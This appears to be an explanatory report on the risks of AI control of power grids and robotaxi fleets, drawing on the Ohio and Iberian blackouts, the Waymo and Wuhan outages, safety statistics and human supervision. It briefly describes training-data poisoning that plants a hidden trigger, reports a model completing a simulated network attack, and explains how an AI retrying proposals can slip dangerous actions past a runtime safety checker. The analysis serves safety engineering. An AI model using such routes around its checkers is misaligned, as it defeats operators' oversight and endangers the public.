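| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and trips at 88% | No alarm; power stations and neighbours soon start phoning |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton hits a tree again and stays off, at 93% | An operator tells IT at 15:42 that nothing is updating |
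| 15:45 | Smaller lines are overloading and failing | Operators realise their system is in trouble, but declare no emergency |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line trips | The cascade begins |

After the grid lost the line at 15:05, it no longer met the N-1 rule. The operators had 30 minutes to fix this, but they didn't know the line was out. Each later loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

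The Sammis–Star line didn't touch a tree. Its relay calculated a ratio:

apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio of voltage to current drops and the relay disconnects the line. A severe overload has a similar effect. Voltage at one end of the line had fallen to about 91% of normal and current had risen to 120% of the line's rating, so the ratio was about 24% lower than at normal voltage and full load (0.91 ÷ 1.20 = 0.76). The relay disconnected the line, as it would have done for a short circuit.

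Relays on many other lines then did the same. Some were backup relays that cover faults well beyond their own line, so they were more likely to react to distant overloads. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, most of them within about three minutes.

A faster controller could have helped a lot before 16:06. The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid measurements for most of the afternoon, so a separate program could have repeated the N-1 check after every loss and raised the alarm at 15:05. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this. Such a scheme doesn't need AI, because a relay can disconnect customers when the voltage falls below a set level.

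A controller running on the same servers would have stopped when they did. Automatic generation control did stop twice, though this doesn't seem to have contributed to the blackout. Once the cascade had started, faster relays would have made it worse, because each relay protected its own line using local measurements, without information about where the power would go next. Investigators found that the fast trips left operators elsewhere less time to recognise the danger.

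NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, rather than to a failed alarm processor or a tree. That is partly fair, since the alarms had failed before and FirstEnergy had no second tool that would have exposed the problem. But the same reasoning would apply to an AI controller, whose owner would still have to decide how to detect when it had stopped working.

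### Too much voltage in Spain

Voltage was too high in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. Light loading on some transmission lines contributed to the problem. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls the blackout the most severe on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

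The explanation depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid. It does no useful work but strongly affects voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which brings the voltage down.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, describes how several reasonable actions combined badly. When voltage and power flows began to oscillate, operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations but reduced the load on some lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Spanish operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They then had to reconnect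 them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the operators ran out of time to connect the rest.

Many Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power as a fixed share of their output, whatever the voltage. A farm set to 10% would absorb 50 MVAr while generating 500 MW, but only 30 MVAr if it cut its output to 300 MW. That reduction would raise the voltage further when it needed to fall. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty.

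Spain also let its main transmission network run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves. The first major loss came at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation tripped in Granada. Another 727 MW tripped at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the others. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, every alternating-current line to France and Morocco had disconnected.

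Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

Faster control of the reactors would probably have helped. Enlit World, another trade publication, reports that the panel found substantial reactor capacity available but unused while the voltage was rising. An automatic switch could have connected it without waiting for an operator. Wind and solar farms that adjusted to the voltage within seconds would have helped too. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically feasible, and most are conventional automation.

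Speed alone would not have been enough. Both countries had automatic schemes that disconnected customers as the grid failed, and these couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise voltage. This could have saved Ohio's grid but was of little use in Spain, where doing it sooner might have made matters worse. The fastest equipment, the protection on individual generators, drove the cascade, and many of its settings didn't match the official requirements or the needs of the grid.

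More spinning machinery, whose inertia slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion on this and its main finding, that voltage control in Spain was ineffective.

A controller trained on earlier blackouts would have had no example like the Spanish collapse to learn from. The simulator in the L2RPN competitions would not have provided one, because it calculates a steady state every five minutes and the collapse took less than 30 seconds. The 2026 challenge entry also chose most of its actions based on the most heavily loaded line, which is the wrong measure to use when light loading is part of the problem. Developers can now add an Iberian-style collapse to their simulations, but they can't simulate a new kind of blackout until someone has imagined or experienced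 it.

### When many operators can make large moves

More capable operators can also destabilise a shared system, at least in a simulation described in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). The research organisation RAND released this exploratory working paper before formal peer review.

The simulation is a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for customers. Generators try to keep costs down and buyers try to earn revenue, but everyone pays a penalty if supply and demand don't match. At each step, the program picks one company at random to choose a new level of output or demand. Better choices are more likely, but bad ones are always possible:

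chance of a choice = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) for all choices

A higher T makes a company more likely to pick the best choice. If one of two choices pays 5 units less than the other, the company picks the worse one about once in 150 turns when T is 1 and about once in 22,000 when T is 2.

Tapia and colleagues mainly studied AI as a source of extra options. A company with AI could jump to any level, while one without it could only move to nearby levels. They tested between one and twelve AI-equipped companies on each side, running each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

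When only a few companies had AI, the combined payoff rose to nearly its maximum, close to zero, and usually stayed there. When more companies had AI, it rose faster, but more runs then dropped towards a much worse state, with a payoff of around −4.5 million. In the baseline version of the game, no run that settled in that state recovered.

RAND's popular account says that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The paper instead says that operators without AI made the system more stable, because their mistakes were small and the next company could usually correct them. A company that could choose any level could make a mistake too large for anyone else to fix.

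Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that acted more often, lost its connection less often or chose more reliably, and none of these changes caused the same drop. But they tested each ability separately, so they never tried AI that had more options and was also better at choosing between them, as real AI might well be. The game also leaves out line failures, so it can't produce a cascading blackout.

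The results are therefore weak evidence about AI and somewhat better evidence for limiting how far any one participant can move at once. Spain's experience also supports such limits, because some power plants there could change their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. But limits can also lower the combined payoff. In the game, it settled at about −970,000 when every company could make only small moves, compared with about −15,000 when a few had AI and a full range of options.

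### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's driverless cars began to block the streets. Fortune reports that some stopped before junctions with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to steer around them. One resident, who was taking an Uber to the airport because the power cut had also closed his train station, found five of the cars at the junction outside his home.

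Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. They treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement three days later, quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It said the outage had caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and that delayed replies had added to the congestion.

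A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests an hour, and a power cut raises requests from 70 an hour to 200. After one hour, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to need help will wait an hour. Meanwhile, the stopped cars may block others, which then need help as well.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo couldn't handle so many requests at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Koopman also asked what would happen in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

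Smith, a legal scholar who has worked on the SAE automation levels, offers other possible causes, which he labels speculation. The power cut may have disrupted the mobile network, or Waymo may have had a poor system for deciding which car to help first. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car separately may be unable to work out that order.

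The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually deal with a dark signal. They don't give a failure rate, because Waymo didn't say how many crossings needed help or how long the cars waited. The unfamiliar part was how many signals were dark at once. Hundreds of cars stopping to check can jam a city, even though a single car doing so causes little trouble.

Waymo said it would tell its cars about power cuts across an area, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. It said the confirmation checks dated from an earlier stage, when it wanted to be especially cautious. Giving the cars more autonomy was a reasonable fix in this case, because the human check had become the bottleneck. But this fix only covers power cuts. A flood or an earthquake could raise different questions across the whole fleet, and the remote staff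 would face the same problem again.

The incident also shows how a failure can spread between sectors. A fault on the grid put out the traffic lights, stopped some trains and overloaded a taxi company's support staff. The jammed streets could have delayed the crews repairing the substation. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators sent staff to substations because they no longer trusted their computers, and an electricity company that did this today would need passable roads. Food supplies are also at risk because shops without backup power can't keep chilled food cold for long, and lorries stuck in traffic can't deliver replacements.

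If AI managed all three systems, separate tests of each could miss failures that involve more than one. A traffic controller might pass every test run with the power on. A grid controller might restore the districts with the most customers first, without accounting for a junction where traffic lights had lost power and repair crews were being delayed. A single controller for power and traffic could account for this, but a fault in it could affect both.

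### A hundred taxis in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)).

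Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a man surnamed Lu describes sitting in the middle of a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides. The car's emergency call system kept disconnecting his calls, and he eventually reached customer service through another number. No injuries were reported, although online videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

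"System failure" could mean a fault in a central server, a communications link or a software update, and the police statement doesn't specify which. But it was almost certainly a common-mode failure, in which many cars fail from a shared cause. If each car had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening, a fleet of 1,000 would average one breakdown an evening, and a hundred at once would be essentially impossible.

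A backup also gives less protection when the same fault can affect both it and the main system. FirstEnergy's backup server offered little protection because it received the stalled alarm program from the first server. Similarly, a simulator can't catch an AI agent's mistake if both use the same faulty measurement.

The cars in Wuhan needed a way to get off the road that didn't depend on whatever failed, such as enough software on board to reach a safe place by themselves. A faster controller that depended on the same thing would not have helped. Human drivers have accidents, but a hundred of them don't stop within minutes because of the same fault. AI could make a transport system safer on an average day and still introduce a new kind of failure.

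The disruption spread to other companies through regulation. A few weeks later, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and halted expansion and new test projects, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide. A wider suspension could disrupt transport in a city that had replaced most of its buses and taxis with robotaxis.

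### Deliberate attacks

Attackers have already cut off electricity remotely. In December 2015, they broke into the computers of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, which left about 225,000 customers without power. Staff restored power within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time using software that could send commands to the breakers automatically.

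In December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and disrupted their communications with the grid operator, but the sites kept generating. A plant that can run safely without instructions is much harder to use against the grid than one that depends on a central controller.

Most attacks on food companies have been for money. In 2021, a ransomware attack made the meat company JBS halt slaughtering at its US beef plants, and JBS paid the attackers $11 million. In 2025, the American distributor United Natural Foods shut down its ordering systems after an attack, and some shops ran short of products. Attackers can stop deliveries without reaching a food company's machinery, because warehouse staff don't know what to send when they can't process orders.

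AI control would give attackers new targets in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the general point that AI tools bring new sources of risk along with gains in reliability. One source of risk is the data the tools use. A false measurement can mislead any controller, but an AI controller might respond in a way nobody has tested. An attacker who corrupted its training data could also plant a weakness that stayed hidden until a particular situation arose.

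Attackers could also target suppliers. If 50 utilities buy a controller from the same company, a successful attack on that company could reach all of them through one update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. That was an accident, but it shows how many systems one supplier's mistake can affect. Installing updates at a few sites first would limit the damage, although it would delay urgent repairs.

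AI is making attackers more capable too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

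The simulation used an office network with no staff actively defending it. To cause a blackout, an attacker also has to understand substation equipment and get past relays and physical safeguards. The 2015 attackers spent months preparing. If AI did most of that preparation, many more groups could attempt such an attack, even if each attempt remained unlikely to succeed.

### Faults that AI could catch

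Defenders can also use AI to search code for weaknesses before attackers find them, and to watch control networks for unusual commands. Industrial networks suit such monitoring because their traffic is repetitive. But a monitor that checks a million messages a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms daily. If real intrusions happen once a year, staff would investigate about 36,500 false alarms for each real one, and might stop taking alarms seriously. An AI agent that investigated each alarm before passing it on could reduce their workload considerably.

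AI might have prevented the 2003 blackout without controlling anything. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year to look for trees, but flights in spring 2003 missed much of the danger because the distance between a branch and a wire is hard to judge from the air. Software can now measure that distance from laser scans and flag the worst places. Trimming a few trees in time would have prevented all three early line failures.

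An AI assistant could also have helped that afternoon. A neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 and 15:19 to ask about a line that had tripped. From about 15:35, a nuclear plant, another power station and one of the company's control centres called about strange readings. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the most critical reason for the delay was that operators rarely shared these clues with each other. Some sat in separate rooms, and they kept separate handwritten logs.

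The 2003 blackout is a strong example of why AI assistants might help grid operators, though such assistants still lack trial results. A current language model could have read transcripts of every call, compared them with the measurements and pointed out that the alarms had been silent for an hour while other companies were reporting trips. This would have been assisted operation, and a reply within a minute would have been fast enough. The model would have needed to run on separate computers from the alarms.

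AI could also give a grid a larger safety margin. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Extra reserves help when a power station fails unexpectedly. They would have helped Spain less, because its grid was short of equipment to hold the voltage down.

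Human error contributed to both blackouts, through neglected trees and ignored phone calls in Ohio and badly chosen protection settings in Spain. But accident reports are a poor way to compare human operators with AI, because investigators study the days when operators failed and rarely the days when one noticed a falling voltage and fixed it.

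## How safe would AI control have to be, and can that be shown?

Failures per hour or per mile give a fairer comparison than accident reports because they also count the time or distance covered without a failure. Engineers in industry, aviation and the power sector already set targets in this form. The strictest targets require failures to be so rare that no company could show a new controller meets them just by running it and waiting for it to fail, so the case for AI control has to rest partly on other evidence.

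### The targets in force

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, into four levels. For functions that work continuously, the highest level allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, or one every 11,000 to 114,000 years, roughly. The lowest level allows up to 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one every 11 years.

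Functions that rarely have to act are judged instead by their chance of failing when called on. For functions needed no more than once a year, the limits run from 1 failure in 10 calls at the lowest level to 1 in 10,000 at the highest, according to a summary by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

The difference matters for AI. If an agent makes 73 errors a year, as in the earlier example, a safety check that misses 1 error in 1,000 would let one through about every 14 years. If the agent made only one error a year, that would happen about once in 1,000 years. NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research institutions, point out that the process industry's version of the standard permits either measure for functions that act often but doesn't explain how to choose.

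The limit also applies to the whole chain of equipment, so engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of its parts, according to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*. If a sensor fails dangerously 4 times in a billion hours, a computer 5 times and a circuit breaker 3 times, the total is 12, so the chain misses the highest level even though each part would meet it alone.

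Aviation regulators want each type of failure that could destroy a large airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ an hour). To set this limit, the rule's designers started with the existing rate of serious accidents, roughly one per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems, a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, which the designers divided among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

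Grid planners in North America commonly aim to have enough power stations that supply falls short of demand only once in ten years. Such a shortfall usually leads to planned, rotating power cuts. The target doesn't cover cascading failures like the blackouts in Ohio in 2003 and Spain in 2025, which happened even though neither place was short of generating capacity.

Comparing the grid, IEC 61508 and aviation figures directly means little, because they cover different kinds of failure. The grid target of one event in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, applies to a whole region running short of electricity. That is more than 1,000 times the maximum rate allowed at the top level of IEC 61508, which applies to the failure of one safety function and may hurt nobody if another layer of protection works. The aviation figure applies to one type of failure on one aircraft. An AI grid controller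 would need its own target for cascading failures, and no regulator appears to have set one.

### Learning from failures that haven't happened

Suppose a controller has run for some time without a failure. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rate × exposure), where exposure means the hours, miles or years of operation. When the rate multiplied by the exposure equals 3, that chance is about 5%. Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so at 95% confidence:

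highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ exposure

Showing a rate below one blackout in ten years (0.1 a year) therefore takes about 30 system-years without a failure, such as one grid for 30 years or ten grids for three. Ten grids that handed over control at the start of 2027 would reach that total at the end of 2029, but they would have to trust the controller before anyone had shown that it was safe. One blackout during that period would raise the requirement to about 47 system-years.

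One blackout in ten years is also a lenient target for a failure as large as the one in Spain and Portugal. Showing that a system meets a target of one in 50 years would take 150 failure-free system-years. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Pooling data from several grids helps only if their conditions vary enough. If ten grids all have mild winters, 30 system-years of data from them may not include a serious ice storm.

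Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out the equivalent for road deaths in 2016. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of getting through one mile without a death was R = 1 − 0.0000000109. As Kalra and Paddock show in *Driving to Safety*, the number of death-free miles needed for a confidence of C is:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

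A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 274 million miles. Waymo had driven nearly that far without human drivers by June 2026, with 271.3 million miles, but this doesn't settle whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo wasn't at fault, but the crash belongs in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who weren't at fault. The national rate also covers freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's miles come mostly from city streets.

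Showing that a rate is below a limit is easier than measuring the rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate its death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that pace it would need 44 years, and longer if its cars were safer than human drivers, because deaths would be rarer.

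Less testing is needed to measure the rate of more frequent events. By the same formula, about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles match the reported human crash rate. Martyn Thomas added, in a discussion of these figures among safety engineers, that the miles would have to cover the same conditions, in the same proportions, as human driving (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, 2016). A low rate of minor failures is also evidence of a low rate of serious ones only if both have similar causes. A grid controller might prevent thousands of small overloads and still be unable to stop a rise in voltage like Spain's.

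### Why updates reopen the question

These calculations assume the system stays the same. If ten grids used a controller that its developer updated every three months, each version would run for only 2.5 system-years. A perfect record over that time would still be consistent with as many as 1.2 blackouts per grid per year. Experience with the old version counts only if engineers can show that the change didn't affect what made it safe. That may be possible when they change one threshold in a set of written rules, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to almost any input.

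Safety engineers have always used other evidence besides test hours. They estimate how often hardware will fail from the failure records of its parts. For software, IEC 61508 and the aviation rules mainly prescribe how people should write, review and test the code. A reviewer can trace each line of that code to a requirement, but can't do this for a trained network because its behaviour isn't written out in lines of code.

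### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers can use simulation to test a controller on rare events many times. Suppose a storm that takes out two important lines happens on one day in 10,000. Engineers could simulate 1,000 such days, and if the controller failed on 20 of them, this type of storm would cause a failure about once in 1,400 years (10,000 ÷ 0.02 days). This estimate depends on knowing how often the storm happens and on simulating the physics accurately. The 2026 grid challenge also used frequent outages, but nobody tied them to real frequencies, so its results can't be converted into a real failure rate in this way. Simulation also can't measure the risk from an event that its designers left out.

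Formal verification proves that a program will stay within a stated limit for every input in a given range. Suppose one unit of a neural network calculates 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 0.5 and 1.1, so a verifier can rule out 1.2 without testing any examples. The verifier carries such ranges through the whole network and splits them into cases when they become too wide.

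In 2017, researchers used this kind of method on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, made of 45 neural networks with 300 units each. They proved, for example, that the system would advise a hard right turn if another aircraft was close by on the left. But the number of cases to check can double with each extra unit, so complete proofs of this kind are out of reach for a language model with billions of parameters. A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. "Never recommend opening this line when that one is above 90%" is easy to write, but "never cause a blackout" would also require a correct mathematical model of the grid.

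In shadow mode, the controller receives live measurements and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out. Engineers compare its decisions with what the operators did. This tests cheaply and safely whether the controller copes with late or missing data, and a hundred control rooms could try it at once. But it can't show what effect the controller's actions would have had. If the controller would have opened a line at 10:00 and the operator didn't, the controller makes its 10:05 decision for a grid where that line is still closed. Years in shadow mode therefore don't count towards the 30 system-years.

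Staged release has real consequences but keeps them small. A utility could let the controller manage voltage in one district, then several, and add line switching later. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) sensibly propose that, for each expansion, every safety requirement should come with a signal people can measure, an action decided in advance, and a named person to alert. Small stages can still miss problems that appear only at scale. A trial with 20 robotaxis would not have revealed how hundreds could jam San Francisco during a power cut.

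### A checker between the AI and the grid

In runtime assurance, engineers put a simple, verified monitor between a learned controller and the equipment. This leaves them with a narrower claim to prove, which is easier than showing that the controller itself is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a reliable baseline controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk.

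On a grid it could work like this:

1. A state-estimation program works out from the measurements that line A is carrying 150 MW. Its limit is 180.
2. The learned controller proposes opening another line, B, to relieve an overload elsewhere.
3. The checker uses the line-opening formula from the 2026 challenge entry and predicts that line A would then carry 190 MW.
4. The checker rejects the proposal, and line B stays closed.
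5. A conventional controller takes over and relieves the original overload by changing the output of two power stations, in a way that engineers have already verified.

A safety checker has to do more than refuse bad proposals, because refusing to act doesn't remove an overload that an outage has already caused. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a checker that simulates each action one step ahead and does nothing if the action looks dangerous. After a forced line outage on a grid with 14 substations, a learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps without the checker and 158 with it, but even with the checker the most heavily loaded line reached an average of 114% of its limit. The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for its charts, so it is more useful for showing how such a checker works than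 for estimating how much it helps.

The fallback also has to take over early enough to prevent a failure. Suppose an overloaded line will trip in ten minutes, and the fallback can reduce its flow by 2 MW a minute. The fallback can remove a 20 MW overload in time, but if the overload is already 30 MW, the line will trip even though it is still in service when the fallback takes over. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, says it is a common error to confuse safe states with recoverable ones. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control over the system than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it couldn't undo what that controller had done.

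Some filters adjust a command instead of rejecting it. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a filter that changes the controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the grid within its limits. Its designers would have to state in advance which disturbances the safety proof covers.

This arrangement could solve much of the problem with updates, because the safety argument would depend on the checker, and the AI behind it could change every week. In a draft paper, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when that holds. A common design fails their test. If a checker wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions and the AI can keep trying, the chance that one gets through is:

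1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% after ten tries, and 92% after fifty

These figures assume that the checker's mistakes on different proposals are independent. That assumption can fail even if the AI isn't malicious, because many systems automatically try again after a refusal.

Wan and colleagues would have the checker set the full list of permitted actions before it receives any proposal. If that list contains no dangerous action, it doesn't matter which AI chooses from it or how often it tries. The AI must also have no other route to the equipment, and engineers must have verified the fallback. The remaining risks add up over time. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a faulty list at each decision could mean about one failure in ten years.

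Runtime assurance would suit electricity grids. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators plan for the worst case when someone wants to connect new equipment, and that manufacturers may refuse to share their control software. With runtime assurance, an operator could verify one filter instead of each manufacturer's undisclosed software. South Australia's distribution company already does something similar by sending many solar homes a changing limit on how much power they may export. Each home's own software can manage its exports in any way that stays within that limit.

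### What gets past the checker

The checker's assessment of the grid can be wrong. A checker that tested only line loads would have missed both the high voltage in Spain and the first tree contact in Ohio, which happened on a lightly loaded line.

Bad measurements are harder to deal with. Suppose a faulty signal shows a line as closed when it is open, and an action that is safe in one case is dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that no checker can then be both reliable and useful. If the two situations look identical and the checker may approve the action at most 1% of the time when it is dangerous, it can also approve it at most 1% of the time when it is safe, even if the grid needs it. Better software can't fix this, so the grid would need another sensor.

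Sometimes no safe action is left. After two power lines fail in quick succession, every available action may leave some equipment overloaded, and a strict checker would reject them all. The fallback system then has to choose the least harmful option, such as cutting power to one district to keep the rest of the region supplied. Engineers have to write the rules for that choice in advance.

### Safety cases and standards

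No single method is enough, so developers increasingly combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a grid controller might claim that the controller won't overload the network. The argument would be that the checker blocks every dangerous action, and the evidence would include a proof of the checker's code, tests of the sensors and a year in shadow mode. A reader can then challenge a specific step, such as the assumption that the line ratings are correct.

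Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough, and uses crash statistics to check that judgment afterwards. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and continued monitoring of the assumptions behind it. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate.

The main weakness of safety cases is that developers usually write their own and want them to succeed. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case should have revealed the danger, but an official review found serious errors in the document and blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe anyway.

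Standards for AI in safety functions are still at an early stage. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-run equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

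Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The part with examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. Even when complete, the series will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. A company that wants to install a learned grid controller before the series is finished will have to agree much of the evidence with its regulator case by case.

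### As safe as people, or as safe as the present system?

The best-known case for comparing machines with people is RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, which argues that driverless cars would improve faster if more of them were on the road. RAND's researchers estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save more lives over time than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Project Bluebird also compares machines with people, by giving its air traffic programs the exam that trainee controllers take.

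According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object to comparing Waymo with ordinary traffic, arguing that a new car full of sensors beats old cars and distracted drivers mainly because it has automatic emergency braking. Most of Waymo's advantage remained in Swiss Re's comparison with recent cars, which partly answers this objection. Infobae also reports Philip Koopman's view that overall safety figures can understate unusual failures and traffic jams.

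Others say a new system should be at least as safe as the whole arrangement it replaces. French railways have long worked on this principle, and the IMO's code applies it to autonomous ships. Dai and colleagues want a stricter standard, arguing that "almost always safe" isn't good enough where rare failures cause most of the harm.

For a network, the safety of the whole present system is a better standard than the error rate of a human operator. An AI that made no more errors than an operator could still make the system less safe if existing checks caught fewer of its errors, or if its errors occurred on 50 grids at once.

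The harm from delaying AI control also differs between roads and power grids. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so if driverless cars are safer, years of delay could lead to many avoidable deaths. Large blackouts are rare, and the loss from keeping human operators on a transmission grid for another five years is mostly financial.

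## Can people supervise systems that act faster than they do?

People can't check a fast system's actions one by one, but they can set its limits, approve its slower decisions and examine its record afterwards. It is much less certain that they could take over if it failed, even though many plans for AI control rely on human operators as the backup.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained the difficulty. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operators have to watch the machine and handle the hardest cases, while the machine does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge thought that even watching the machine could be impossible. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, a person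 can't tell in real time whether those decisions are right.

### Watching, practising and taking over

People are poor at watching for rare faults. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 people without pilot training did several flight tasks at once while an automatic system looked for engine faults and sometimes missed one. They caught about 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when its reliability varied, probably because they kept checking it.

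Professionals have the same difficulty. In a 2001 simulation, 18 air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it.

The evidence on skill loss comes mostly from pilots. In one study, 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total experience did. In another, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The second result is more worrying for grids, because a grid operator's work is nearly all mental.

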